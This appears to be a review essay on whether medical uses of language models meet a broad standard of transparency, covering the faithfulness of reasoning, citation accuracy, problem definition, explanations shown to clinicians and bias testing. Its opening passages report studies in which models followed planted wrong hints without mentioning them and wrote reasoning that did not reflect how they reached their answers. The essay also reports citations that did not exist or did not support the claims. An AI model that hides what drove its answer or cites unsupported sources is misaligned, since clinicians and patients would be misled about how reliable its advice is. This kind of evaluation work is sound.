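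Hints provide better evidence because the researchers know what changed the answer. Afolabi and colleagues added a line to each question stating that a particular wrong option was correct. The models chose that option 74% to 85% of the time, and their accuracy fell by 65 to 74 percentage points. ChatGPT and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint in their explanations, while Claude mentioned it about half the time. Barez and colleagues cite a warning that such tests can overstate unfaithfulness. Few doctors would write "the correct answer is option B", but many would write "I think this is pneumonia" and could then mistake the model's agreement for a second opinion.

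Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, changed clinical details instead of removing them. When they changed "acute mountain sickness" to "chronic mountain sickness", one small model kept reasoning about the acute form and recommended the same drug. Across the 11 models whose reasoning they could read, 72.9% of such edits left the answer unchanged and did not appear in the reasoning. But two clinicians judged that the original answer was still defensible after 98.5% of the edits they reviewed. Some edits changed only the patient's age or sex, which the reasoning did not need to mention when they were irrelevant to the case.

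The same study found that corrupting the written steps or asking for an answer without them hardly affected accuracy, so the models apparently did not need the steps for exam questions. Barez and colleagues suggest that written reasoning may be more faithful on harder tasks, where a model cannot reach the answer without it. Bolla and colleagues' results fit this suggestion, but they had only 23 hard questions. For now, a doctor can use the written reasons as an argument to check against the patient, but should not assume that they record how the model got its answer.

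### Where does an answer come from?

The data component is harder to apply. Developers of the leading models publish little about their training text, so a hospital cannot find out whether a model learned about sepsis from current guidelines, old textbooks or internet forums. *Evidence Synthesis of the Ethical and Legal Challenges of Generative Artificial Intelligence* reports that models often gave patients no references unless asked, and that some references did not exist.

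Retrieval-augmented generation is a partial substitute. The software searches a collection of documents for relevant passages and gives them to the model along with the question, so the answer can cite them. Mesinovic and colleagues hope this will let models support their statements with textbooks, guidelines and studies, but warn that retrieval can fail too.

Language models often cite sources that do not support their statements. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) describes a 2025 study by Wu and colleagues, in which 50% to 90% of medical responses from seven models were not fully supported by their sources. Even with web search, about 30% of GPT-4o's individual statements were unsupported. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) found that nearly all the citations from two of three open-weight models (models anyone can download) referred to real papers. But in the better of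 the two, only 41% of the real citations fully supported the claim, judging by the cited paper's title and abstract.

In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) searched Google for 3,611 health questions in September 2026 and examined the AI Overviews, the generated summaries above the search results. They estimate that the cited page supported 56.7% of statements with a citation. One overview contained advice to a parent to keep a child awake after a bump on the head, which none of its sources recommended. Overviews without sources were more common for high-risk questions (17.6%) than for low-risk ones (6.4%), the opposite of what the four phases call for.

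Asking for exact quotations helps some models more than others. *Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave 14 models sections of four clinical guidelines and asked them to support every claim with an exact quotation. The best models fully supported 72% to 78% of their claims. Claude Opus 5 attached a genuine quotation to 98% of its claims, but the quotations fully supported only 37% of the claims. When Zhang and colleagues searched the same sections for better quotations, the figure rose to 85%. Most of the claims therefore had a basis in the guidelines, but a busy doctor who read only the attached quotations could not have confirmed that.

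Purpose-built tools can cite sources more accurately. *Evidotes* (2026) describes a tool that adds scientific evidence and other patients' experiences to online health posts. Of the tool's 621 quotations, 96.7% matched their sources. A doctor reviewed 50 claims and found that the quoted source directly supported 43. A hospital has to measure citation accuracy in the product it plans to use, because results for another product with the same kind of model may be very different.

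Even when a citation supports a model's statement, the statement may not have come from the cited passage. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* cites research showing that whether a model attaches a citation is separate from whether it used the cited passage as its source. For example, a model may have learned a drug dose in training and found a matching guideline afterwards. The doctor can still check the dose, which may be what she cares about most. But Agnoli and colleagues found no relationship between how well an overview's sources supported it and how accurate it was by physicians' standards, so checking the citations is not enough to establish that an answer is accurate.

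### Who defines the problem?

*Artificial intelligence in otolaryngology* contrasts systems that developers build and validate for one narrow diagnostic task with language models, whose reliability may vary between clinical contexts. The user of a language model makes many of the choices that a developer would otherwise make. For example, a doctor who asks whether the invented intensive care patient is "at high risk" hasn't specified the outcome or the time horizon, as she would by asking how likely the patient is to die during this hospital stay. Two doctors on the same ward could get different answers about the same patient because they asked different questions.

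Language models are an improvement on the care programme that predicted cost in one respect, because the doctor can see the question she typed. But she usually cannot see the standing instructions that the company or hospital has added to her question.

She also cannot see how the developers defined a good answer. According to *Critique of impure reason*, people compare several answers to the same question, and a smaller model learns to predict which they prefer. The developers then train the language model to score highly on those predictions. Human preference is a proxy label for a good answer, much as cost was for illness. People may prefer an answer because it is clear or reassuring, even if it is less accurate. In a small comparison by Afolabi and colleagues, lay people found ChatGPT's answers harder to understand when physicians rated them more accurate and complete.

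The four phases are meant to give each use its own requirements, but one conversation can move through several phases. A doctor who asks for a discharge summary is in phase 1. If she then asks whether the patient should go home on warfarin, she is in phase 3, though she is using the same model on the same screen. Phase 1 is not always low-risk, since a summary that omits an allergy can lead to a dangerous prescription. A hospital can list the uses it has approved and tested, but it also has to check what staff are asking the model.

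### Explanations that answer back

A doctor who doesn't understand a language model's explanation can ask it another question, which she can't do with a chart, but the second answer comes from the same model and may repeat a mistake in the first. Primary care doctors interviewed for *Exploring the Role of Large Language Models in Primary Care* check answers by asking further questions and by looking at the references. Ehsan and Riedl describe a more systematic approach, in which software breaks a question into simpler ones whose answers the user can verify. If the model gets those wrong, the user has a reason to distrust its answer to the original question. Ehsan and Riedl cite evidence that this helps people judge when to trust a model.

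In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) tested explanations without conversation. They asked 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 published cases each. Some had no AI. Others saw GPT-4's diagnosis alone, a list of five possible diagnoses with short reasons, or one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The step-by-step version raised accuracy by 12.2 percentage points over no AI and by 7.2 points over the diagnosis alone.

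The list of possible diagnoses did not significantly improve accuracy, even though listing alternatives is normal medical practice. When the first diagnosis on the list was wrong, radiologists followed it 63% to 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for wrong step-by-step advice.

Some of the benefit probably came from better advice. GPT-4 was right in 16 of the 20 cases when it reasoned step by step and in 15 when it gave only a diagnosis, which could account for several of the 7.2 points. When Spitzer and colleagues kept only the cases that GPT-4 got right in every format or wrong in every format, the step-by-step reasoning made no significant difference. They also did not test whether the reasoning was faithful to the model. If the reasoning helped, it may have given the radiologists medical arguments they could compare with the scan.

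Physicians who can question a model freely may not benefit much. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases. Those with access to a language model had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those without it, and the difference was not significant. The model on its own scored 16 points higher than the physicians who worked without it.

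There is less evidence about whether fluent language makes doctors more likely to accept mistakes. *Augmentation or erosion?* considers it plausible but found no study that tested it directly. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in real clinics where doctors' notes were nearly indistinguishable with and without help from a pre-consultation chatbot. This is some evidence against wholesale copying, but it could also mean that the doctors paid little attention to the chatbot.

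Patients may be less able than physicians to judge the quality of a model's answers. Afolabi and colleagues showed five physicians and ten lay people three models' answers to 30 questions from an online health forum. The physicians saw clear differences in quality between the models, but the lay people rated all three about equally well.

### Changing only the patient's age or sex

A language model is easy to test for one kind of bias. The tester changes "man" to "woman" in a case description, leaves everything else the same and compares the answers, ideally over several runs so that random variation is not mistaken for bias. Rao, Boutrous and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Bias in Medical Applications of Large Language Models*, list these counterfactual tests among the methods in use, but note that there is no unified framework for applying them in healthcare. They are still reviewing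 the evidence and have not yet published results.

Xu and colleagues swapped patients' ages and sexes in exam questions and measured the spread between a model's best and worst accuracy across the original and altered versions. Among the 11 open models, the average spread ranged from 9 to 30 percentage points. These spreads are hard to reconcile with another of the study's results. BioMistral had a spread of 22 points, yet it changed its answer after only about 1% of the edits to clinical evidence, a group that includes the age and sex swaps. Such rare changes could hardly move accuracy that far on the same questions. Only some questions mention an age or sex, so the accuracies may come from different sets of questions. If so, much of the spread is unrelated to bias.

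A model's answer can be fair even if it changes with the patient's sex. An ectopic pregnancy, for example, can explain abdominal pain in a woman of 25 but not in a man, so clinicians have to decide which differences are justified. An unchanged answer is limited evidence of fairness, because descriptions of real patients differ by more than one word. A hospital still needs to compare error rates between groups.

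### What can a hospital find out?

Most of the wide definition still makes sense for language models, but a hospital has to apply it to a particular use of a particular product.

| Component | Does it carry over? | What a hospital can test | What developers would have to disclose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | Yes, but written reasons alone do not provide it | Whether answers change when facts or hints change, and whether the reasons mention it | The workings of closed models and, for some, the full written reasoning |
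| User experience | Yes | Whether staff and patients understand answers and reject wrong ones | Little |
| Data | Only for the documents a system retrieves | How often citations support the statements | What text the model learned from |
| Problem definition | Yes, but users share the task with developers | Whether the model works for each approved use, with typical questions | Standing instructions and how training rewarded answers |
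| Bias and fairness | Yes | Error rates by group, and answers when only age, sex or ethnicity changes | Whom the training data represent |

Almost nobody outside the company that developed a language model can currently meet the wide definition's requirement for training data. Researchers can examine the internal workings of an open-weight model, but the download seldom includes its training data. A hospital that applied the wide definition strictly would therefore have to reject nearly every language model, even for writing discharge letters. It would be more practical to tell staff that the training data are unknown and to limit the model to tasks where they can check its answers against the patient's record or a guideline.

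The results of these tests may not stay valid for long. Mesinovic and colleagues point out that companies release new versions quickly and that regulators struggle to keep up. A hospital that tests a model in March may be using a different one by June, under the same name. The hospital needs a contract that fixes the version or requires notice of changes, so that it can repeat the tests before staff rely on the new model.
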